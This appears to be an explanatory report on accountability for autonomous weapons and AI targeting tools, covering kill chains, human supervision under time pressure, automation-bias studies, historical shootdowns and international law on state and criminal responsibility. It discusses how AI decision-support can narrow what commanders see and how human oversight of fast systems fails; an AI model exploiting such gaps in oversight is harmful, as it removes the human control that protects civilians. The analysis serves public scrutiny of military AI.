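# Military accountability and public expectations in autonomous, high-speed warfare

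## What are machine-speed warfare and military accountability?

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which a computer system completes its part of an attack before a person could check it. The system may carry out the whole attack, as when a ship's gun shoots down a missile by itself, or a single stage, as when software sorts surveillance data into a list of places to bomb. Military accountability is the duty of soldiers, commanders and governments to explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Armed forces have long met this duty through processes such as internal investigations, courts martial and parliamentary hearings. Nearly all of these reconstruct what particular people knew and decided, which becomes harder when a machine did much of the sorting and the people had little time.

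### One attack, step by step

At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, somebody supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 p.m. a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater there. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the episode to introduce the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result.

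The kill chain has six steps in American doctrine, as Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains. To *find* is to identify a target from intelligence, here the reported sighting. To *fix* is to work out its coordinates, and to *track* is to keep watch in case it moves. To *target* is to choose the weapon and the aircraft or ship that will carry it, here the B-1. The crew then *engages*, or attacks, and someone *assesses* what the attack did. In Baghdad, the crater was easier to assess than whether Hussein had died. He had survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

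The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* classifies attacks like this one as dynamic targeting, which is used for targets found too late to include in the regular plan. Deliberate targeting is planned in advance and can include moving targets as well as buildings. Speed matters in a dynamic attack because forces must complete every step after they sight the target and before it disappears.

A machine can take over any of the steps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the usual candidates in CNAS (2021): acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in its final approach. The US military eventually fielded weapons with autonomy in all of these functions. Asking whether a human is involved is therefore of little use without specifying the step.

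Two common phrases describe a person's control over a weapon system's attacks. A person is *in the loop* when each attack needs that person's approval. A person is *on the loop* when the system can attack without approval while the person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first phrase to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

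### Three ways to divide the work

Automatic air defence is the most familiar arrangement. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on American warships, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only deployed weapon of its type that does all this autonomously. People make their decisions beforehand. They set the criteria for identifying a threat, and the crew chooses when to switch the system on. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the result a narrow envelope with human-set parameters, where "envelope" means the limits of place, time and target type within which the machine may fire.

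Under American policy, a gun like this is still an autonomous weapon system. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines the term to cover any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The 2023 text exempts supervised defensive systems from an extra round of senior approval if they protect crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire at equipment rather than at people. Much of the safety case depends on that restriction, because a missile diving on a ship has no civilian use, although an aircraft near the ship may have one.

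With a decision-support system, software handles the early steps and a person formally approves each attack. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and rank targets for American forces in the 2026 war with Iran. Software of this kind determines which places appear on the target list and in what order. A commander then makes a real decision about whether to strike, but starts from a list that someone or something else drew up. The War on the Rocks essay calls this the "triage trap," in which the software can determine which options a commander ever sees.

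Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages one target every 173 seconds. The War on the Rocks essay calculates about 86 seconds per decision from a widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in a day. Neither number measures how long anyone looked at a given target, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. But the pace shows why people worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The tools are still getting faster. Tucker's (2026) *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports on software agents, programs that carry out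 several steps of a task on their own.

The American directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would belong.

Other weapons choose their own targets after people launch them. A person decides whether to launch the weapon, in what area, and against what class of object. The weapon later picks the particular object and attacks it. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. The V2U, a more recent Russian drone, can select and attack targets with no radio link to an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

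Whether a weapon falls into this group depends on how specific the human choice was. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. The chair of the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons made a similar distinction in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The chair said that a system that picks its own targets within a class is not exempt from the label just because a person named the class.

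Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is doubtful that the commander's original decision still covers each attack.

Whether a drone's operator is "in the loop" or "on the loop" also depends on orders as much as on engineering. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The same drone could fall into either category under different orders, so anyone investigating an attack needs to know the drone's settings and the operator's orders. After a 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded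 that the drones had acted fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

### Why armed forces want speed

Defence against incoming missiles is the simplest case for letting weapons fire without human approval of each shot. A ship's crew has very little time to react to a fast missile at close range, and an attacker can fire several at once to overwhelm them. If someone had to approve each shot, approval might come after impact. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the argument supports defence within set limits and doesn't easily extend to a drone that searches for people to attack.

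The next reason is jamming, because an operator can't steer a drone or approve its attack once the enemy has cut the radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could keep each drone on course if the signal failed. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had already selected. In both cases, the software carried out a task that a person had defined. Jamming is a reason to let machines *select* targets only when the link fails before a person has chosen one, the situation the V2U reportedly suits.

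Against mobile targets, speed helps in the early steps of the chain. In Baghdad, 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned, so faster analysis and approval would have saved more time than a faster aircraft. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" for lack of analysts. That shortage is a reason to use decision-support tools, without changing who decides whether to strike.

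The most far-reaching argument for autonomy is that an opponent may be faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine presents current practice as human in the loop and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. It adds that future speed and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument in September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Some writers had already named the imagined end point "hyperwar", meaning combat so fast that people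 drop out of most decisions.

This last reason is harder to test than the other three because it depends on what rivals will do. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, but his example was a generic sensor-triggered gun and he named no programme. The War on the Rocks essay accepts that a democracy must at least match its adversaries' capabilities, but argues that abandoning oversight to keep pace would also sacrifice the legitimacy that holds its alliances together. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay, goes further and treats acceleration as a political choice that governments could decline to make.

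### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a frigate's air-defence gun destroys a foreign civilian helicopter. A junior officer switched the gun on under orders. Months earlier, a staff officer ashore widened the threat criteria to catch slow drones and ignored a tester's warning that the new criteria might also match helicopters.

The junior officer helped to *cause* the deaths, since they would not have happened if she had left the gun off, but a person can cause harm without being at fault. *Moral responsibility* means that blame would be fair, and blaming her is harder to justify than blaming the staff officer, because she had no reason to suspect the change and he had a warning in front of him. *Criminal liability* is narrower still, because a court must find the state of mind that the crime requires (mens rea). Many war crimes require intent or knowledge, and carelessness with a warning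 may fall short of that, so the staff officer could deserve blame without being guilty of a crime.

*State responsibility* means that if the attack broke international law, the frigate's government must answer to the helicopter's government, even if no individual ever stands trial. *Compensation* is money for the victims' families, which a government can pay without admitting fault. *Political accountability* means the defence minister may lose her job, although she had never heard of the threat criteria.

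So the junior officer bears causal responsibility and perhaps no other kind, while the minister bears political responsibility without having caused the harm in the ordinary sense. Distinguishing these kinds of responsibility helps clarify the "responsibility gap", an alleged situation in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The claim mainly concerns moral and criminal responsibility, so even where it holds, a state may still owe reparation and a minister may still have to resign.

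### To whom an armed force answers

Courts can demand evidence and testimony, and they can punish a person or order a payment. They need a case within their jurisdiction, and a criminal court also needs a defendant and proof of a crime. They seldom rule on individual decisions to strike. The Oxford Political Review essay counts judicial review among the checks that have shaped how governments conduct operations but have not intervened in individual attacks.

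The chain of command can demand much more, and sooner, because a superior can order a report, relieve an officer, retrain a unit or withdraw a weapon without proving a crime. The revised American doctrine holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they used. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. A legal review must accompany each approval, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need. The weakness is that the institution is judging itself, as in the Pentagon's investigation of the 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Internal inquiries also depend on investigators being able to recover the reasoning behind a strike. After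 a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, but the War on the Rocks essay warns that nobody could do the same for a target that software nominated through a process no one can trace.

The public questions the military through legislatures and the press. A legislature can withhold money or authority, summon officials and send in auditors. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the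 system after deployment. The sample was small and self-reported, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The auditors could only recommend changes, and the principles are set out in a memo that doesn't have the force of a department instruction.

Journalists can't compel anyone to answer questions, but they can reveal decisions that the public wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. The Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine without telling the public, and Bloomberg reported the change in June 2026. The latest public edition was still the one from the Department of Defense (2018), so citizens and most journalists could not read the current rules to judge an attack by them.

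## How much can a human supervisor do in the time available?

How much a supervisor can do depends on whether their own side set the deadline. A ship's crew facing a missile can't get more time, because the missile's speed and the distance at which the ship first detects it determine when it will hit. Officers checking a list of proposed targets mostly work at a pace their own side chose.

### Two time budgets

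The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying anti-ship missile until it is close. If the missile flies 5 metres above the water at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, a radar 15 metres above the water first detects it about 25 kilometres away. That leaves 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds, before it hits.

A ship's crew can spend only part of a missile's approach deciding whether to fire. Suppose the radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the captain wants to destroy it at least 10 kilometres out to leave time for a second shot. The missile takes 50 seconds to reach that distance, and an interceptor averaging 600 metres per second needs about 17 seconds to get there, so the ship must fire within 33 seconds of detection. If the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real, 23 seconds remain. With four missiles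 arriving together, one officer approving each shot would have less than six seconds per missile. Extra officers could share the work, but they would still have no more than 23 seconds for each missile. If the missile flew at 900 metres per second, the crew would have no time to decide, because the interceptor's flight would take up the whole interval.

War on the Rocks calculated that the pace of bombing in the war with Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, allowed 86 seconds per decision. Several people can share this work. If each target needs 30 minutes of review, the day's list requires 500 hours of work, or about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, the command would need at least 63 people, and more in practice because proposals arrive in bursts. Cutting each review to five minutes would reduce the number on duty to four.

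Twenty-one reviewers is not many for a large armed force. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison is rough, but a command that freed up anywhere near that many staff could assign 63 of them to review and still keep most of the reduction.

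Even fewer people could review the targets that planners prepared before the war, such as headquarters and air-defence sites. Three people working ordinary days could complete 500 hours of review in about a month. But reviews go out of date when, for example, a building's use changes, so someone has to check each target again shortly before the strike. A high tempo leaves less time for that second check. Planners can't prepare early for targets that appear during the fighting.

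So the second time limit is partly a choice about staffing and tempo. A government can assign more reviewers, strike fewer targets a day or accept shorter reviews. But if the rules require a single commander to approve every strike, that commander has an average of 86 seconds for each one, even working 24 hours without sleep, no matter how many reviewers assist. Several officers could share the approvals, which would move the decision to lower ranks.

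Some parts of a review are harder to speed up than others. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser answer "could we" strike and a policy adviser answer "should we". In the essay's example, an enemy commander could lawfully be bombed but is in secret ceasefire talks. Software may find him faster, but somebody still has to decide whether killing him is worth losing the talks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises a related concern, that decision-support systems increase the scale and speed at which forces can generate and attack *lawful* targets. Checking each target carefully wouldn't address that concern, because it is about the total number of targets attacked.

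### How supervision fails

Supervisors can also fail when they have enough time. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that putting a person in or on the loop doesn't guarantee that they can intervene. The supervisor may not understand the system, be able to watch every step, or act quickly enough. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz lists what definitions of meaningful human control usually require: adequate information about the target, the system and the setting; a predictable and well-tested system; a trained operator; and a chance to act in time. She doubts that people working inside fast AI systems can meet these conditions, because the software increasingly shapes what they see and how they reason.

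The oldest problem is sustaining attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like dial for an occasional double jump of the hand, and they began missing jumps within half an hour. Software that highlights possible threats offers only limited help. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test in which people searched for undersea threats. Highlighting brought no improvement when they were alert. As they tired, their detection with highlighting didn't get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

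Automation bias can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gives its supervisor very little practice at catching its errors. People who seldom do a task by hand also get worse at judging whether a machine has done it properly.

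A bad display can waste the little time a supervisor has. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot supervising armed drones whose software rapidly supplies a list of targets. The pilot, who is also flying an aircraft, might not notice that one entry on the list is an airliner wrongly tagged as a threat.

Officers also face pressure not to veto. An officer who blocks a shot at a real missile may lose the ship, and everyone will know whose decision it was, while one who approves a mistaken attack can blame the software, the analysts and the superior who set the pace. Orders can add to this pressure. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures and should not be called operator bias.

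### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. A petty officer checked a schedule of civilian flights and missed Flight 655, apparently because the time zones confused him. When the airliner did not answer radio warnings, the captain fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

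He had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The display made this easier because it gave the aircraft's altitude as a number on a small screen, without directly showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, an operator had to compare successive readings during a gunfight.

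Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as a case of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. This seems to overstate what Aegis did. It had collected data that pointed to an airliner but had not identified the plane as one, and in Fogarty's account the crew misread the numbers rather than distrusting them.

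On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander had only ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

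*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two Patriot shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, worsened by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot force afterwards, criticised its unquestioning trust in automation and its reliance on rote drills. He thought automated systems required more expertise from their crews, not less as the Army had assumed, because the crew's remaining job was to recognise the unusual case in which the machine was wrong.

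An order to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have been useless or harmful in 2003. Both crews lacked a quick way to check the machine's data, or their own reading of it, against an independent source.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds per picture, with part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

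Among people who received AI advice, those with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers. Their predicted rate of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least about AI and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn its limits. However, these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

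*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in person and another with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was useless by design. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

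When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, even though the researchers had programmed the robot to introduce itself as fallible. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, so the second group, which took part online, did worse than chance. However, no participants took part as trained military personnel, they never learned whether they had been right, and once the mark had gone they had nothing to check the advice against. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real targeting.

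People may be swayed as much by a human adviser as by a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) assigned 62 American military cadets to work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-post simulation. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five possible trade-offs between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share who changed was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show how often advice misleads people, only how easily it sways them.

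Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the public. Where the advice was wrong, the statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow it. The cadets also took the adviser's quality into account, switching almost twice as often when it was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, or West Point may admit people who are good at such tasks, though the difference persisted after an adjustment for practice scores.

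The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This result looks much weaker because the number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence of aversion. Researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion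 and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

These findings differ partly because the tasks did. People deferred most in Holbrook's task, where they were unsure and couldn't check anything. The cadets could look at the wings and tail again, and the Israeli personnel were professionals who had the harm to civilians in front of them when they weighed the decision. So it matters a great deal whether reviewers can see the evidence for themselves, and training probably helps. But none of these studies tested an officer reviewing hundreds of mostly correct recommendations over a long shift, with a superior waiting for the next one. Bias should be greatest under those conditions, going by Lyell and Coiera's review, and they resemble a fast campaign far more than a test with ten pictures of aircraft does.

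### The moral crumple zone

If supervisors often can't do much, it may be unfair to blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this worry in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice doing so, and much of the public account then centred on pilot error.

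The officer with 23 seconds to approve an interception is in a similar position. The log will record that the officer authorised the shot, but may not record that there was no time to question the track, or that refusing would have meant overruling a system the Navy had trained everyone to trust.

The two military cases only partly fit Elish's idea. Fogarty's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the mistake to the crew, although it also recommended improving the display. Yet the Navy did not punish the captain and later decorated him for his service. The British inquiry into the Tornado identified many causes, including the Patriot's classification criteria, its crew's training and the jet's transponder. So blame doesn't automatically fall on the nearest operator, and where it falls depends largely on how far back investigators are willing to look. Elish's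 idea could also be used to excuse an operator who had time to act but ignored a clear warning.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a case where accepting blame seems right. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in the same place. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He was wrong even though every input agreed, so human judgment is no guarantee either. But he knew his men, could have asked them what they saw, and had the authority to wait, while an operator clicking through a ranked list may have none of these advantages.

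### Setting the limits beforehand

Much of this argument assumes that control has to happen in the last few seconds. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that the legal debate about checking targets has likewise concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. The reply is that a commander can exercise control earlier, by setting the kinds of limits on area, duration and target type that already apply to automatic air defences.

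Suppose a captain allows the ship's gun to fire by itself only at objects within 5 kilometres that are heading for the ship, faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 100 metres, and only for the half-hour it takes to pass through a strait. Flight 655 was at about 4,000 metres when the missiles hit it, so the height limit alone would have excluded it. The same limit would also stop the gun from firing at a missile that climbs and then dives. Narrower limits protect bystanders but expose the crew to more danger. Setting the limits beforehand gives the captain hours rather than seconds to weigh this trade-off with advisers.

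When people control a weapon by setting its criteria in advance, they can also make mistakes at that stage. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were generic, covering many such weapons from around the world, although narrower criteria could have matched those Iraq was likely to have. Whoever chose the criteria helped cause the loss of the Tornado long before the Patriot crew had their one minute to decide.

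The number of civilian vehicles a drone is likely to encounter depends on the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. Imagine a drone that searches for missile launchers in a district where one civilian lorry of similar shape enters each 100 square kilometres every hour. If the drone searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter an average of 0.125 such lorries. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, the average is six, which is 48 times as many. With a sensor that mistakes one lorry in ten for a launcher, the expected number of false identifications rises from about one in every 80 flights to more than one in every two. These rates are invented, but someone ordering the longer search needs real ones, or at least a defensible estimate.

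Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander has the difficult job of predicting who will enter the area and what else the sensor may mistake for a target. An enemy who learns the weapon's limits may also park launchers among lorries. Circumstances can change while the weapon is in the air, for example if the soldiers it is hunting surrender, so permitting it to attack over a long period is risky unless someone can cancel the permission.

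Wood and Rebera also point out that when software has learned to recognise objects from large sets of data, nobody may be able to explain why it classifies things as it does. Users may therefore not know which mistakes are possible, and can't write limits to prevent them. They believe that well-trained practical judgment, including judgment about when not to use the system, can make up for some of this. That is plausible for officers who have watched the system fail in varied tests, but without that experience they would have little to base their judgment on. The type of limit also matters, because a weapon restricted to "tanks" may hit anything the software mistakes for one, while a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes can hit only what is there, however badly it classifies. Ramos draws a similar distinction from experience. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at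 high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be aiming a rifle or hanging out laundry.

For decision-support systems, the equivalent limits are thresholds and quotas. Early press reports alleged that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets, had only seconds to assess each target. Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect, and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, whoever set that level had made much of the decision before operators reviewed any names.

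The number of strikes in a day is another such setting. If ten reviewers are on duty around the clock and each target takes 30 minutes, a command can review 480 targets a day. A commander who orders 1,000 with the same staff cuts each review to about 14 minutes.

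## Who is answerable under existing law?

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do with a weapon, whoever or whatever chose the target. Convicting an individual is much harder, because most war crimes require proof that someone meant to hit civilians or knew they would be hit. Military codes also punish carelessness, but armed forces seldom apply them to mistakes made in combat. Families can sue for compensation, but immunities defeat most claims, at least in American courts.

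Suppose an army launches a drone at 6 a.m. to search 40 square kilometres behind enemy lines for three hours and destroy military lorries. The drone is an autonomous weapon system that has passed its tests and its legal review. A colonel chose the area and the hours, a lieutenant launched the drone, and a private company wrote the software that recognises vehicles. At 8:20 the software classifies a country bus as a military lorry, and the drone destroys it, killing 19 passengers. The enemy has jammed the radio link, so the unit doesn't learn about the bus until the evening news.

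*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a real attack with some of these features. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

### The state whose army launched the drone

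The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Attribution is easy in the case of the bus. Under Article 4, the acts of a state organ, such as an army, count as the state's own. The state acted when the colonel chose the search area and the lieutenant launched the drone, so nobody has to decide whether the drone acted or who fired the weapon. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, leads to the same result. It makes a state at war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case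 demands". It applies here because the people who launched the drone are members of the armed forces, even though the drone is not.

Some writers look instead to Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's instructions, direction or control. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the argument needlessly hard. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that financing, organising and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and even selecting their targets, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. The bus's government would face that test only if, for example, the army had given the drone to a militia that launched it independently. The paper is about cyber weapons, but the point holds for any weapon that a state's own forces use.

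The harder question is whether destroying the bus broke a rule. Attacks directed at civilians are unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks that rule when its forces honestly and reasonably mistake civilians for soldiers. If such a mistake doesn't break the rule, the victims' government has to show some other breach, usually that the army took too few precautions. An army that took every feasible precaution might then owe nothing for harm caused purely by a software error. Proposals for "war torts" would remove this difficulty by making states pay for serious harm without proof of a crime.

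Even a government with a good case may have no court to hear it, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and relied on treaties protecting civil aviation. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The aviation treaties Iran relied on don't cover buses. The passengers' families would also struggle to sue the foreign state in their own courts, since the ICJ held in 2012 that states are immune from such suits over what their forces do in armed conflict. The most likely outcome is a negotiated payment, or a claims commission if the two governments set one up after the war.

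### What a war crime requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. It also makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 25 makes people criminally responsible if they commit a crime themselves or through someone else, order it, or help commit it.

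Under Article 30, a person must normally act with both intent and knowledge. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have taken those words to mean near certainty. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant facts, for example that the vehicle is a civilian bus.

If the lieutenant knew about the bus and launched the drone to hit it, he committed a war crime and the drone was his weapon. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks such an order or program would almost certainly leave a trace in the system. But in the case as described, neither officer knew the drone would attack a bus, so a court could not convict them.

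Suppose instead that the colonel had read a test report showing that the software mistakes one bus in five for a lorry in low morning light, and approved the flight anyway. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness, and courts disagree about whether that is enough to convict. Heller writes that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for everything except command responsibility, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted it in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges rejected it in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. The colonel would have a case to answer under the ICTY's approach but probably not at the ICC, because a one-in-five risk falls far short of the certainty required there.

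Large numbers of flights complicate the question of intent. A drone that attacks a civilian lorry by mistake once in 80 flights probably won't do so on any given flight. If a general orders 400 flights, the expected number of mistaken attacks is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A prosecutor might argue that the general knew civilians would die, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Generals who order long bombing campaigns also know that some bombs will go astray, and this knowledge alone doesn't make them war criminals.

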